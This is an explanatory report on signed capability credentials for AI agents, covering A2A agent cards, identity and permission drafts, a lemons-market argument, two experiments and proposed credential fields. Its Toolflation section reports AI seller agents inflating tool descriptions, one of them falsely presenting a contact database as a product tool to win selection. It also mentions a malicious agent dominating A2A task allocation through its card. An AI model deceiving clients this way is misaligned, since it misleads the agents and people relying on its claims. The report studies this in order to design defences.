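# Capability credentials for AI agents: proving competence before an unknown agent joins a multi-agent system

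## What a capability credential is, and what it adds to identity and permission

A capability credential is a signed statement by a named party about how well a particular AI agent does a particular kind of task. A company, or software acting for it, can check the credential before giving work to an agent that someone else built. The credential resembles a trade certificate, in that an examiner tests the candidate once and many employers can then rely on the result. Most designs for these credentials date from 2025 and 2026, and most are still proposals or prototypes.

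Suppose a law firm uses an AI planning agent to review a commercial contract. The agent splits the review into parts and looks for other agents to do some of them. One part is to summarise the indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover certain losses of the other. The planning agent finds three candidates in a public registry and has to choose one. Each lists the same skill, "summarise indemnification clauses", and each comes from a company the law firm has never dealt with.

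*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) describes a version of this case with a single candidate. The outside agent runs on a small, cheap model that does not reliably track which party indemnifies which, so it returns a tidy but incorrect summary. The planning agent copies the summary into the final document. Nothing in the exchange reveals the error, because the summary arrives on time and in the right format.

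### How agents find and call one another

An agent is a language model with the instructions, tools and control code that let it carry out tasks. Agents that list the same skill can therefore run on different models, and even those on the same model can differ in quality because one has better instructions. An agent's provider is whoever builds or runs it for others to use. The client is the person, organisation or agent that decides whether to give it work. Here the client is the planning agent, which cannot inspect the three candidates' models or control code.

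The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol from the AI company Anthropic, defines how an agent uses a tool or a data source. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), also open, defines how one agent delegates a task to another. Google released A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. According to Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026), more than 150 organisations support A2A, and its frozen version 1.0 dates from March 2026.

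Under A2A, a provider publishes an agent card, a machine-readable file with the agent's name, its skills, the addresses where clients can reach it and how they must log in. Clients can fetch the card from a fixed path on the provider's web domain or find it through a registry, a searchable directory of cards. In Google Cloud's documentation, each skill on a card has seven fields (identifier, name, description, tags, example requests, accepted input types and accepted output types), none of which holds a success rate.

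The card has a field named "capabilities", but it covers communication features, such as whether the agent can send partial results while it works. If a client asks for push notifications that the card does not offer, the protocol requires the agent to return a specific error. Ghumare describes no comparable rule for skills, and remarks that the example requests on a card are "closer to product copy than to documentation".

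A2A also treats the remote agent as opaque by design. The client receives a card, a task number and a series of status reports. The final statuses are completed, failed, cancelled and rejected. "Completed" doesn't show whether the result is correct, so a summary that swaps the two parties gets the same status as an accurate one.

Mittal compared MCP tool descriptions, A2A agent cards and the function-calling format that OpenAI popularised. All three describe how to call a skill, but none has a field for how often the skill succeeds, the evidence for that, or when the skill should be retested. A careful provider and a careless one can therefore publish the same card, and a client can't tell from the card which provider is careful.

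### Three questions and one form of answer

Before the planning agent sends out any clauses, it needs to know the other agent's identity, permissions and competence. Identity covers who the agent is and which organisation is responsible for it. Permission covers what it may do, with which documents and on whose behalf. Competence, in this case, is how well it summarises indemnification clauses. A translator who comes to work at a court would establish the same three things with a passport, a building pass and an examination result. Permission doesn't prove competence, just as the building pass doesn't prove that the translator is fluent in Portuguese.

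Answers to all three questions can be given as Verifiable Credentials, a format standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes three roles. An issuer writes and signs a statement about somebody or something. A holder keeps the statement and shows it when asked. A verifier checks it and decides whether to trust the issuer. In the contract case, a testing laboratory might issue a competence credential, one of the three candidate agents would hold it, and the planning agent would verify it.

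The issuer has two very large, mathematically linked numbers called keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the other. It computes the signature from the private key and the exact text of the statement. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the text and was made with the issuer's private key. If a provider changes a score of 71 percent to 91 percent after the issuer has signed, the check fails.

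A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. A credential can therefore refer to a long test record by its hash. Anyone who later obtains the record can recompute the hash to check whether it is the same file.

Both tools protect only the origin and wording of a statement. Google Cloud's documentation shows that an agent card can carry a signature, but the signature confirms only that the provider wrote the description of its own agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions that must hold before a recipient can rely on an identity document for an AI system: the document arrived unaltered, its stated author wrote it, it belongs to the system at the other end of the conversation, and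 the recipient trusts the author. The paper adds that the content can still be wrong when all four hold, because an author can make mistakes.

### Identity and permission in practice

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for the first question that builds on the internet's domain names. A provider applies to a registration authority with a domain, a version number and at least one address for the agent. The authority checks that the provider controls the domain. It then obtains two certificates, one for the domain and one for a name that combines the domain and version number, and enters the registration in a public log. Operators can add entries to this log but cannot alter old ones without detection.

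A client that meets the agent later can choose how much to check. The lowest tier, Bronze, is the ordinary certificate check that a web browser performs. Silver adds a comparison with a fingerprint in the domain's own records, and Gold adds a check of the log entry. The tier describes the client's checks and does not grade the agent. Courtney and colleagues state that the registration authority answers only the question "Who are you?" and does not judge whether the agent is well governed or well behaved.

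*Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026) addresses the second question by proposing a signed token that expires quickly, after a day in the paper's example. The token lists permissions as pairs of a resource and an action, and it contains a hash of the human instruction that started the work. Suppose a lawyer at the firm tells the planning agent to review the contract, and the agent receives permission to read and comment on it. When the planning agent delegates the clauses, it can obtain a narrower, read-only token for the outside agent. The narrower token cannot outlast the first, and it contains the chain of tokens above it, so revoking the lawyer's original grant also revokes every token below. The chain can be at most ten delegations deep.

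Both documents are Internet-Drafts, working papers that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless renewed. Yakung's draft has one author and is set to expire on 27 September 2026.

If all three candidates pass both checks, each belongs to the company on its card and holds a valid token to read the contract but not alter it. The planning agent can identify which company to complain to, but it still has no reason to prefer one summary over another. The agent that confuses the parties may belong to an honest company that never tested it on this kind of clause.

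A dishonest provider can deliberately exploit the same gap. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDID* that an agent can pass identity authentication and then misstate its abilities to attract work. They cite an analysis of A2A by the security firm Trustwave SpiderLabs, in which a malicious agent could dominate task allocation through the contents of its card, without breaking any identity check.

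Designers of security systems often use the word "capability" to mean a permission, which adds to the confusion. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents, has signed credentials for skills and tools, and its "capability boundary" is the set of permissions an agent may use. Before a provider grants access to a tool, it checks that the permissions the tool needs fall within that boundary. This check is sensible, but it doesn't measure how well the agent uses the tool. A client who reads that a product offers "verifiable capabilities" has to find out whether the vendor means permissions or competence.

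### The life of a credential

Xu and colleagues reduce the handling of credentials to four operations: request, issue, present and verify. A competence credential needs a test before the issuer signs anything, and some way to end when the result no longer holds. With invented numbers, and with one of the three candidates under the name of Agent B, the whole course looks like this:

1. The issuer gives Agent B 200 indemnification clauses for which lawyers have already recorded who indemnifies whom, and counts the correct summaries. It also notes the configuration, which is the exact combination of model version, instructions, tools and control code.
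2. The issuer writes the result into a credential (182 of 200 correct, say) with the date, an expiry date, a hash of the test record and Agent B's public key. It signs the credential and sends it to Agent B's provider.
3. The planning agent asks Agent B for evidence and sends along a random number that it has never used before. Agent B signs the credential and the number together with its own private key. An impostor who recorded an earlier exchange cannot replay it, because the number would be different.
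4. The planning agent checks both signatures and the expiry date, and looks up whether the issuer has withdrawn the credential. It then decides whether it trusts this issuer to test legal summaries.
5. Near the expiry date the issuer tests Agent B again and renews the credential. If the provider changes the model before then, or the issuer finds a fault in the test, the issuer revokes the credential early.

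Most of step 4 is quick computation. The last part, deciding whether to trust the issuer, is a judgement, which Xu and colleagues avoid by assuming that the issuer does its work correctly. Step 3 proves only that whoever answers has access to Agent B's key, so a provider could keep the key and switch to a cheaper model the day after the test. The signatures are an easier problem than deciding exactly what the credential should state, giving a client a way to know that the test took place, and detecting a switch to a cheaper model.

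### Where things stand in late 2026

Commercial work has gone mainly into identity, permission and payment. NewCore, which sells agent identity to businesses, raised $66 million, and Catena Labs raised $18 million for open-source identity protocols, according to *Who verifies the verifier?*, a September 2026 article in Biometric Update. Google, Visa and Mastercard all have payment schemes for agents. The article draws on a white paper from Indicio, which sells digital credentials, so it may overstate the urgency. Even identity is far from settled. In a survey of more than 1,600 technical leaders cited in the article, 46 percent still had agents log in with shared keys, which show only that the agent has the key.

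The launch of x401, a protocol from the company Proof, shows how the industry frames the problem. A website can use x401 to ask an agent for evidence of who is behind it and what that person authorised. In Help Net Security's *Proof’s x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), an executive of the payments company Circle says that "the first two questions any agentic transaction has to clear" are how the agent pays and who it is. Neither question is about competence. A site can request evidence of age, membership, affiliation, signing authority and other trusted claims, so the format would not rule out a test result. Proof had the system in production by October 2026, according to its announcement in PYMNTS's *Proof launches x401 so AI agents can prove who they represent*.

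Similarly, United Airlines said in November 2026 that it would block unauthorised outside agents after unintended purchases and account changes. In Biometric Update's *Indicio*, the dispute is over whom an agent works for and with what authority. An airline in that position worries about a stranger spending a customer's miles, and a test score for the agent would not help much with that. The law firm has a different problem, and fewer companies seem to be selling a solution to it.

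Published work on competence credentials is mostly designs and small prototypes. *TessIndex* (2026) proposes an identity system for agents. Its goals include verifying claimed capabilities and issuing a tamper-resistant receipt for each check. Mittal proposes a layer of tested and signed claims above MCP and A2A, but reports no measurements of a live system.

Two groups have built credential systems for agents. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues, at the Technical University of Berlin, set up four agents in two separate domains and had them exchange credentials over A2A. These credentials can cover roles, capabilities and authorisations. The issuer grants one once the requesting agent has authenticated itself, without testing its skill. The group found the exchange feasible, but also found limits when the language model alone controlled the security steps. Xu and colleagues ran their system on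 a test network of the Ethereum blockchain, where operations took seconds and cost less than one US dollar each. Their system challenges the agent at the moment of contact on conditions such as its current context and workload. Both evaluations tested how credentials are handled, and neither examined whether clients who rely on them get better work.

The Agent Name Service may be able to carry competence credentials. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it intended to launch the service as an open standard, with supporting statements from Cloudflare, Cisco, GoDaddy and Salesforce. According to the announcement, users will be able to verify an agent's permissions and whether its code remains unchanged. That goes beyond the draft by Courtney and colleagues, which leaves proof of what an agent is running to future work. The Agent Name Service's own page, *Verifiable identity for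 AI agents*, still described the specifications as drafts in November. An agent's registration can link to an optional document listing outside claims. The document is intended for items such as security audits, but it could also include a signed test result. Courtney and colleagues have not yet defined standard types for those claims or a way to accredit their issuers.

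## Why an agent's own description is not enough

Without a competence credential, the planning agent has to choose among its three candidates using agent cards that look alike. George Akerlof's 1970 paper "The Market for 'Lemons'" (American slang for bad used cars) describes what happens in a market when buyers can't see quality. The seller of a used car knows its faults and the buyer doesn't, so the buyer offers the price of an average car. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell. The average car on the market gets worse, buyers lower their offers, and more owners of decent cars drop out.

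Mittal applies Akerlof's argument to agents. Every agent has a reliability, r, which is the probability that its result on a task of a stated kind is correct. The client never sees r, but it does see the agent's advertised skill, a. Under MCP and A2A, a amounts to a yes or a no, because the card either lists the skill or leaves it out.

Suppose that half the agents that list "summarise indemnification clauses" are right 90 percent of the time and the other half are right 50 percent of the time. A client that cannot tell them apart can expect only 70 percent reliability. Suppose also that clients pay $10 multiplied by the reliability they expect, and that the better agent costs its provider $2 more per summary to run. If clients could see each agent's reliability, the better provider would charge $9 and the other $5, so the better one would earn $2 more per summary after costs. Because clients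 see only the card, both providers charge $7, and the better one earns $2 less. Each provider therefore does best by switching to the cheaper model. Once they have all switched, clients pay $5 for 50 percent reliability.

Good providers can also leave the registry. One that can charge $8 to customers who already know its work has no reason to accept $7 from strangers.

Mittal proves that a better provider can't set itself apart by writing a more convincing card as long as claims take no money or effort to make. If the phrase "highly accurate" led clients to expect 90 percent accuracy, weaker providers would add it to their cards too, and clients could no longer learn anything from it. Economists call such claims "cheap talk" when the listener can't check them.

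### When honest advertising pays

The remedy is to make false claims expensive. Mittal writes g for what a weak agent gains when clients mistake it for a reliable one, which in the example is $4 per summary ($9 minus $5). He writes c for everything the false claim costs the agent, such as the expense of faking a test result or the work it loses once clients catch it. When c is greater than g, the weak agent earns more by advertising honestly.

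His appendix adds that the evidence must also be affordable for reliable agents, which will not pay more than g for it. Suppose a credential costs a reliable agent $1 per summary, while a weak agent would have to spend $4.50 to obtain it by cheating. The reliable agent keeps $8 of its $9, or $6 after the extra running cost, and both are better than the $5 it would get without a credential. The weak agent would keep $4.50 by cheating, so it settles for an honest $5. (In the appendix c covers only the extra that the weak agent pays on top of the honest agent's cost, $3.50 here. By that definition c has to exceed g minus the honest agent's cost, and the simple rule "c greater than g" is exact only if honest agents get their credentials free.)

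A real test can make a false claim of competence harder to sustain than a true one, because an agent that already summarises clauses well passes without special effort. This isn't possible where nobody can check the answers, or where a provider caught making false claims can return the next day under a new name. Mittal accepts that the problem may have no solution at the protocol level in those cases.

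The argument is conceptual, and its only numbers come from a small simulation in which weak providers are right 55 percent of the time and good ones 92 percent. When advertising is free, the reliability that clients receive falls to 55 percent within a few rounds. When c is one and a half times g, it stays near 92 percent. Mittal chose the values himself and queried no language model, so the simulation only illustrates the algebra. Whether real agents behave this way depends on whether providers exaggerate whenever it is free and profitable, and whether clients then learn nothing from the advertisements.

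### An experiment with real tools

Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), from Google, Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, tested both assumptions in *Toolflation*. They took ten data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram from the Apify store, a marketplace where developers charge for use of their tools. The tools are simpler than agents. Each takes a product or an account and returns a record with fields such as price or number of followers.

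That simplicity let the researchers measure what every tool could do before the market opened. They ran each tool on 30 products or accounts and checked twelve fields for each, which gave 360 questions per platform. On Amazon, the best tool could answer 92 percent of the questions, and four of the ten tools could answer none. A buyer choosing tools at random would succeed 28 percent of the time on Amazon and 35 percent on Instagram, while a buyer that always chose the best tool for each question would succeed 98 and 94 percent of the time.

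In the market, a buyer agent received one question and ten tool descriptions in random order, each at most 300 characters, and had to pick one tool. It saw no provider names, ratings or prices. The buyers were two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

A seller agent wrote each tool's description. It saw the provider's original text, the tool's input format, one real output record, the competitors' descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the previous round. Its instructions were to get selected more often in the next round, and they mentioned neither exaggeration nor honesty. The first round used the providers' original texts, and the sellers could rewrite them before each of the next nineteen rounds. There were 20 markets, and each used one of five models for all its sellers.

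Tang and colleagues counted three things in each description:

- **Claimed fields** are those of the twelve that the description lists.
- **Unsupported claims** are listed fields that do not appear in the output record the seller had in front of it.
- **Overclaimed fields** are listed fields that the tool returned for fewer than half of the 30 products or accounts.

The second count measures honesty and the third measures accuracy, and they can differ. Suppose a tool's sample record contains a star rating, but the tool returns ratings for only ten of the 30 products. A seller that lists ratings has evidence for the claim, but the claim still misleads buyers.

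The number of claimed fields grew in all 20 markets, which the paper calls toolflation. Descriptions also became less accurate under every seller model. On Amazon, the providers' own descriptions contained an average of 0.4 overclaimed fields. By the last five rounds, the average was between 0.9 and 1.6 under four of the models and 5.6 under Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. About half of what the Gemini sellers listed was missing from the record they had seen. Gemini 3.8 Flash also did the counting, which could have biased the counts, but Claude Opus 5 repeated the work on a sample of descriptions and agreed on at least 97 percent of the decisions.

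The table shows results for the best tool and the buyers, averaged over the last five rounds. Each range covers the two buyer agents and any repeated runs.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Best tool's share of choices, Amazon | Best tool's share of choices, Instagram | Buyer success, Amazon | Buyer success, Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The providers (first round) | 63% | 80% | 87–89% | 74–80% |
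| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 75% | 91–92% | 78–92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 65% | 83–94% | 89–92% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 43% | 89–94% | 90–93% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 86% | 87–90% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 16% | 26–34% | 40% |

With Gemini sellers, buyer success fell from 89 percent to about 30 percent on Amazon, which is close to random choice, and from 77 to 40 percent on Instagram. The sellers had copied the most popular descriptions until the texts were nearly alike. In one Amazon round, six tools opened with the same sentence as the product tool they had copied. Buyers then chose the first tool in a randomly ordered list for 61 to 79 percent of the questions.

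One of the Amazon tools was a database of sellers' contact details, which could not answer any of the 360 questions. Claude Code never chose it as long as its Gemini seller described it accurately. From the fourth round, the seller presented it as a product tool, with the same field list as the real product tools, and Claude Code chose it up to 53 times a round. Twice the seller went back to describing a contact database, and both times Claude Code stopped choosing the tool until the seller resumed the false description. Under the four other seller models, the same tool ended the experiment with an accurate description and no selections from Claude Code.

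### Does exaggeration matter if buyers are unharmed?

Most of the sellers in this experiment did the buyers little or no harm, which is a serious objection to the lemons argument. In 16 of the 20 markets, buyer success ended no more than seven points below its starting level, and in 11 of those 16 it ended higher. Descriptions that name specific fields helped buyers match tools to questions. On Amazon, even the providers' original texts brought buyers within about ten points of the best possible result. An agent's own description can therefore contain useful information, and the collapse that Mittal predicts occurred under one of the five seller models.

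However, a client can't count on being in one of the markets where buyers fared well. All the sellers had the same incentive and the same instruction, so buyers were protected only if the model writing the descriptions didn't exaggerate. An agent card doesn't show which model wrote it or what instructions the provider gave it.

The wording of a provider's instructions to its agent can greatly affect whether buyers succeed. Tang and colleagues repeated part of the Amazon experiment with an added sentence telling Gemini sellers to list only what their tools return. Buyers succeeded 94 percent of the time over the rounds they compared, compared with 41 percent under the neutral instruction. When the sellers were instead told that their revenue depended entirely on being selected, buyer success was 30 percent. Neither change had much effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. A provider that wants more business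 can leave out the sentence about honesty without the law firm knowing.

Exaggeration also hurt the best providers, even where buyers were unaffected. In seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform, the most capable tool lost at least ten percentage points of its share. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the seller on Amazon, that tool ended with 90 percent of Claude Code's choices and only 8 percent of Codex's. Buyers still got capable tools, but the provider of the best one lost business. Mittal expects such a provider to stop paying for quality. *Toolflation* can't confirm that, since the sellers could change the descriptions but not the tools.

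The law firm's case is also harder than the one in the experiment. Some of the Amazon tools collected product data and others collected reviews or contact details, so one honest sentence about each is enough to tell them apart. The law firm's three candidates do the same task and differ only in how often they get it right, and a sentence from each is not enough to choose between them. Errors are also harder to notice in the law firm's case. A buyer can see when a price it asked for is missing, but a summary that swaps the two parties looks complete.

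The danger in practice could be larger or smaller than in the experiment. All ten sellers in a market ran on the same model, so the experiment did not show how one exaggerating seller would fare among nine restrained ones. It also deliberately removed providers' names and past results, which clients may have in practice.

### Bids and measured skill in a contract review

A second experiment is closer to the law firm's situation. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and two universities, had an agent assign the review of a software contract worth $180,000 a year to a legal, a commercial or a generalist reviewer. This allocating agent has the same job as the law firm's planning agent. Each reviewer first submitted a bid rating its own ability. The allocating agent then picked one, condensed that reviewer's report and passed the summary to an approval agent.

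The researchers planted three defects in the contract. The least conspicuous was a clause that let subcontractors in any country process the company's data, which broke a company policy that only the legal reviewer could see. Ten models each played all the roles three times under each of eight sets of conditions, for a total of 240 runs. In 149 runs (62 percent), the allocating agent passed over the legal reviewer, which the researchers call misrouting. The generalist received 57 percent of the reviews and caught the data clause in 35 percent of them, while the legal reviewer received 38 percent and caught it in 84 percent.

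To test whether the bids matched real skill, Ma and colleagues had every reviewer examine the contract alone. They converted self-ratings of low, medium and high into 0.33, 0.66 and 1.00, then subtracted each reviewer's average solo score on the three defects. The commercial reviewer overrated itself most, by an average of 0.148, which is less than half a step on the scale. The generalist's average gap was −0.001, although its instructions gave it a reason to seek work.

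So the generalist won most of the reviews without overrating itself on average. Its overall rating did not show the allocating agent that the generalist couldn't look up the company's policy. The set-up also favoured the generalist. The allocating agent had a 12-hour deadline and had nearly used up its budget for specialists, while the legal reviewer's instructions pushed it to quote a realistic estimate of several days. The allocating agent misrouted the review in 23 of 30 runs under the standard conditions, and this rate fell by 56.7 percentage points when the researchers removed the deadline pressure from its instructions. The overall rate of 62 percent therefore reflects pressures the researchers built in and is a poor guide to how often companies would make the same mistake.

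In another condition, the reviewers could revise their bids in one round of competitive bidding. The generalist's wording became more assertive in 12 of 30 runs and less assertive in 7. On the lemons argument, bolder bids should have led to worse choices, but misrouting was 16.7 percentage points lower than under the standard conditions. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 40.0 points lower to 3.3 points higher, so thirty runs on a single contract are too few to tell whether competition reduced misrouting or slightly increased it.

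Ma and colleagues also tried something close to a credential, giving the allocating agent a plain-text registry of independently attested abilities. Misrouting fell from 23 runs in 30 to 16, which still left more than half of the reviews with the wrong reviewer. This is also a rough estimate because there were only 30 runs, but it suggests that good evidence of competence doesn't help much when the client cares more about speed.

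### Dishonest, mistaken and vague claims

The two experiments contain different kinds of unreliable claim, which need different remedies. A dishonest claim contradicts evidence the seller already has. The clearest example is the contact database that had a product tool's description, and the count of unsupported claims measures how common such cases are. Penalties can deter dishonesty because a provider that knows the truth can weigh c against g.

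A mistaken claim overstates what the agent can do, but the provider or the agent believes it. Mittal calls the resulting failure "confident-wrong" because the answer is fluent and well formed but false, with no intent to deceive. He adds that language models judge their own competence poorly, so asking the agent how good it is doesn't solve the problem.

*Toolflation* contains claims of this kind too. The Amazon descriptions that Claude Opus 5 wrote for Claude Code had an average of 0.9 overclaimed fields and 0.5 unsupported ones, so an average of at least 0.4 overclaimed fields per description must have appeared in the sample record. The seller had seen the tool return these fields once and could not tell from one record that it usually failed to return them.

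The threat of a penalty does little to prevent mistakes, because a provider that believes its own claim sees no risk in making it. A test works against both mistakes and lies. If the provider of the agent that confuses the parties had to test it on 200 clauses before advertising the skill, the provider and the law firm might both be surprised by the score.

Vague claims are harder to disprove because they contain nothing definite for a test to contradict. The main counts in *Toolflation* ignore phrases such as "all fields" or "complete data", so Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 look for them separately. On Instagram, 30 percent of the providers' original descriptions made such a claim. The share rose to 48 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash sellers and fell to between 4 and 20 percent with sellers using the other models, which mostly replaced the sweeping phrases with named fields. The Gemini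 sellers on Instagram may therefore have exaggerated more than the count of unsupported claims shows.

"Summarise indemnification clauses" is narrower than "all fields" but still vague. It describes both an agent that is right half the time and one that is right nine times in ten. The weaker agent's provider hasn't lied, and the law firm can't hold the provider to anything until the provider specifies which clauses the claim covers, what counts as a correct summary and how often the agent produces one.

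## What the credential should state

A test score would be more useful to the planning agent than three identical agent cards. But "91 percent correct" is nearly as vague as "highly accurate" until the client knows what the issuer tested, which tasks it used, how many there were and when it ran the test.

### Model, configuration, instance or provider

A credential has to name whatever was tested to produce the score. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes extending OpenID Connect, a common standard for logging in to websites, so that an agent's token has separate fields for its model, the model's version, its provider and the running instance. It requires all of these except the version, which it only recommends.

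A competence credential should name the agent's harness as well as its model. A harness is the control code that passes each task to a model and carries out its answers. The same model can score very differently with different harnesses, so one test of a model can't cover every agent that runs on it. In September 2026, the ARC Prize foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, its set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. The Standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter, at a cost of $19,000.

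The harness mattered more than the model's reasoning effort. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points above its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Many news reports, including TNW's, compared the 99.9 percent with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. A client that compared two credentials by model name and score could make the same mistake.

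OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It describes a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning and condensed conversations switched on. OpenAI has an interest in reporting the higher score, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

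The score applies to the whole configuration of model, instructions, tools and control code. The drawback is the cost of retesting, since the old score may no longer be accurate after any of these changes.

The most useful credential names the configuration as its subject, and adds Agent B's public key and the provider's name so that the client can connect the result to the agent that answers. A running instance may exist for only a few minutes, too short a time to test it separately. A credential for the provider would remain valid after a change of model and could certify, for example, that the company tests every release, but the law firm could not learn from it how often Agent B is right. Instances of one configuration can still differ if the agent remembers earlier jobs, so the credential should also state whether the issuer tested the agent with an empty memory.

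### How much 91 percent can show

In the example from the first section, Agent B summarised 182 of 200 clauses correctly, or 91 percent. An issuer could also get 91 percent from a test of 100 clauses or 1,000. Agent B's reliability is its success rate on all clauses of this kind, nearly all of them untested, and a small sample can easily include too many simple ones.

A 95 percent confidence interval gives a range for the true reliability. An issuer that computed such a range for each of many tests would capture the true value about 95 percent of the time. The Wilson interval is a good method for counts of correct answers. With p for the share correct, n for the number of tasks and z = 1.96, its two limits are:

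(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 91 correct out of 100, the interval runs from about 84 to 95 percent. For 182 out of 200, it runs from 86 to 94 percent, and for 910 out of 1,000, from 89 to 93 percent. Testing ten times as many clauses makes the interval about a third as wide.

Small tests can produce perfect scores. An agent with 20 correct summaries out of 20 has a lower limit of 84 percent, about the same as that of an agent with 91 out of 100. A client that sorted candidates by score alone would put the first agent well ahead on very little evidence.

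Suppose another of the three candidates got 176 of 200 clauses right, or 88 percent. The 95 percent interval for the difference between the two agents runs from about 3 points in that candidate's favour to 9 points in Agent B's, so the planning agent can't tell which is better. If both agents summarised the same 200 clauses, an issuer could compare them clause by clause. That usually narrows the interval, because a hard clause tends to be hard for both. This is one reason a credential should identify the exact test set.

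The interval accounts only for chance in which clauses the issuer picked. It assumes that the issuer picked them independently and at random from the kind the client will send. Two hundred clauses from ten contracts by one drafter contain less information than 200 from different contracts. No formula corrects for an agent that has already seen the answers.

### What existing formats contain

Several published designs have fields for part of this information. Xu and colleagues give a sample capability credential for their AgentDID system. Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025) propose AgentFacts, a signed description of an agent, in *Beyond DNS*. Their directory, the NANDA index, would hold only a short record pointing to it. *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025) adds eight claims about agents to a format that devices use for signed statements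 about their identity and condition. *InterSAGE* gives each skill a signed manifest, and Mittal sketches a "descriptor" that would sit beside a skill on an agent card.

The table compares what each design or its printed example includes.

| Field | AgentDID, Xu and colleagues | AgentFacts, Raskar and colleagues | EAT claims, Huang | Skill manifest, *InterSAGE* | Descriptor, Mittal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
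| What it identifies | Agent | Agent and its version | Agent and its model | Agent and the skill's code | Skill and model version |
| Input limits | None | Languages, text length | None | None | About 8,000 tokens |
| Measured result | 0.785 out of 1 | 4.8, no scale | None | None | About 0.91 |
| Sample size | None | None | None | None | Yes |
| Test set and version | Yes, with a hash | None | None | None | Named benchmark |
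| Test date | None | Date of last audit | None | None | Yes |
| Tools allowed in the test | None | None | None | None | None |
| Cost limit | None | None | None | None | None |
| Expiry | Not in the sample | One year | Not among the new claims | Client checks it | Thirty days |

The result in the AgentDID sample is 0.785, the unweighted average of four scores from AgentBench, a general test of agents: 0.82 for planning, 0.75 for tool use, 0.68 for operating-system tasks and 0.89 for lateral thinking. The law firm could learn little about indemnification from any of these. The sample also links to the full report and includes a hash of the test data, but the hash starts with the same characters as the SHA-256 hash of an empty file, so it is probably a placeholder. Xu and colleagues treat the underlying model as a separate attribute, so a client might need a second credential to find out which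 model scored 0.785.

The AgentFacts example describes a translation agent from Salesforce. Its performance score of 4.8 has no stated maximum, and its availability of 99.93 percent measures how often the agent responds, not how often it translates correctly. The example also includes an auditor's name and a link to the audit record, which are more useful. However, the certificate names Salesforce as both provider and issuer, and is dated 17 days before the audit. The example advertises translation between more than 25 languages but lists six. It is only an illustration, but a signature would protect all of these entries equally.

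Neither Huang nor *InterSAGE* has a field for measured reliability, but both describe the agent's components more precisely. Huang's claims include a fingerprint of the model, and separate parts of an agent, such as its planner, can have their own signed tokens. The sample list of capabilities contains search methods, model names and tools, so an agent could truthfully publish the same list and still confuse the parties to a contract.

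A client that uses *InterSAGE* compares permissions and also checks who signed each manifest, whether the manifest belongs to this agent and whether it is still valid. The paper concludes that "an agent cannot advertise capabilities it does not possess". Possessing a skill here means holding the code package and the permissions to run it, so an agent can possess a skill and still be right only half the time when using it.

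Mittal's descriptor is the closest to what the law firm needs. It would include a reliability of about 0.91 on a named benchmark, the benchmark's size and date, and a warning that accuracy falls beyond roughly 8,000 tokens (word fragments that a model processes), or about 6,000 English words. Mittal considers the evidence behind the number the most important field, since a provider can easily invent the 0.91.

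The descriptor also lists "backend version v3.2". Mittal uses "backend" for the model alone, without the instructions, tools and control code around it, so that entry would stay the same after a harness change like the one that moved Astra's score by 37 points. The descriptor would also need to state the test's cost limit and define a correct summary.

None of these designs comes with evidence that clients use it to choose agents. In the AgentDID prototype, the issuer filled in stored templates and signed them. Raskar and colleagues describe an architecture with prototype components, and *InterSAGE* leaves benchmarks and deployment experience to later papers. Huang's June 2025 draft expired that December. Mittal leaves the descriptor's exact format to future work but explains how it could spread gradually. The extra fields are optional, and a client that finds none can treat the agent with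 caution and test it directly.

### A full credential for Agent B

A credential that includes the missing fields is still short. The invented entries below continue the example of 182 correct summaries out of 200.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Name and public key of the testing laboratory |
| Agent | Agent B's public key and its provider's name |
| Configuration | Exact model version; hashes of the instructions and control code; memory empty before each task |
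| Task | Summarise one indemnification clause from a commercial contract in English |
| Correct result | Two lawyers agree that the summary names who indemnifies whom, for which losses and up to what amount |
| Input limits | One clause and its definitions, up to 8,000 tokens |
| Overall result | 182 correct, 11 declined and 7 wrong out of 200; 95 percent interval from 86 to 94 percent |
| One-way clauses | 116 correct out of 120 |
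| Mutual clauses | 66 correct out of 80 |
| Test set | Name, version 1.3 and hash; each clause from a different contract |
| Tools allowed | Search within the contract; no internet access |
| Cost limit | $0.50, 60 seconds and one attempt per summary |
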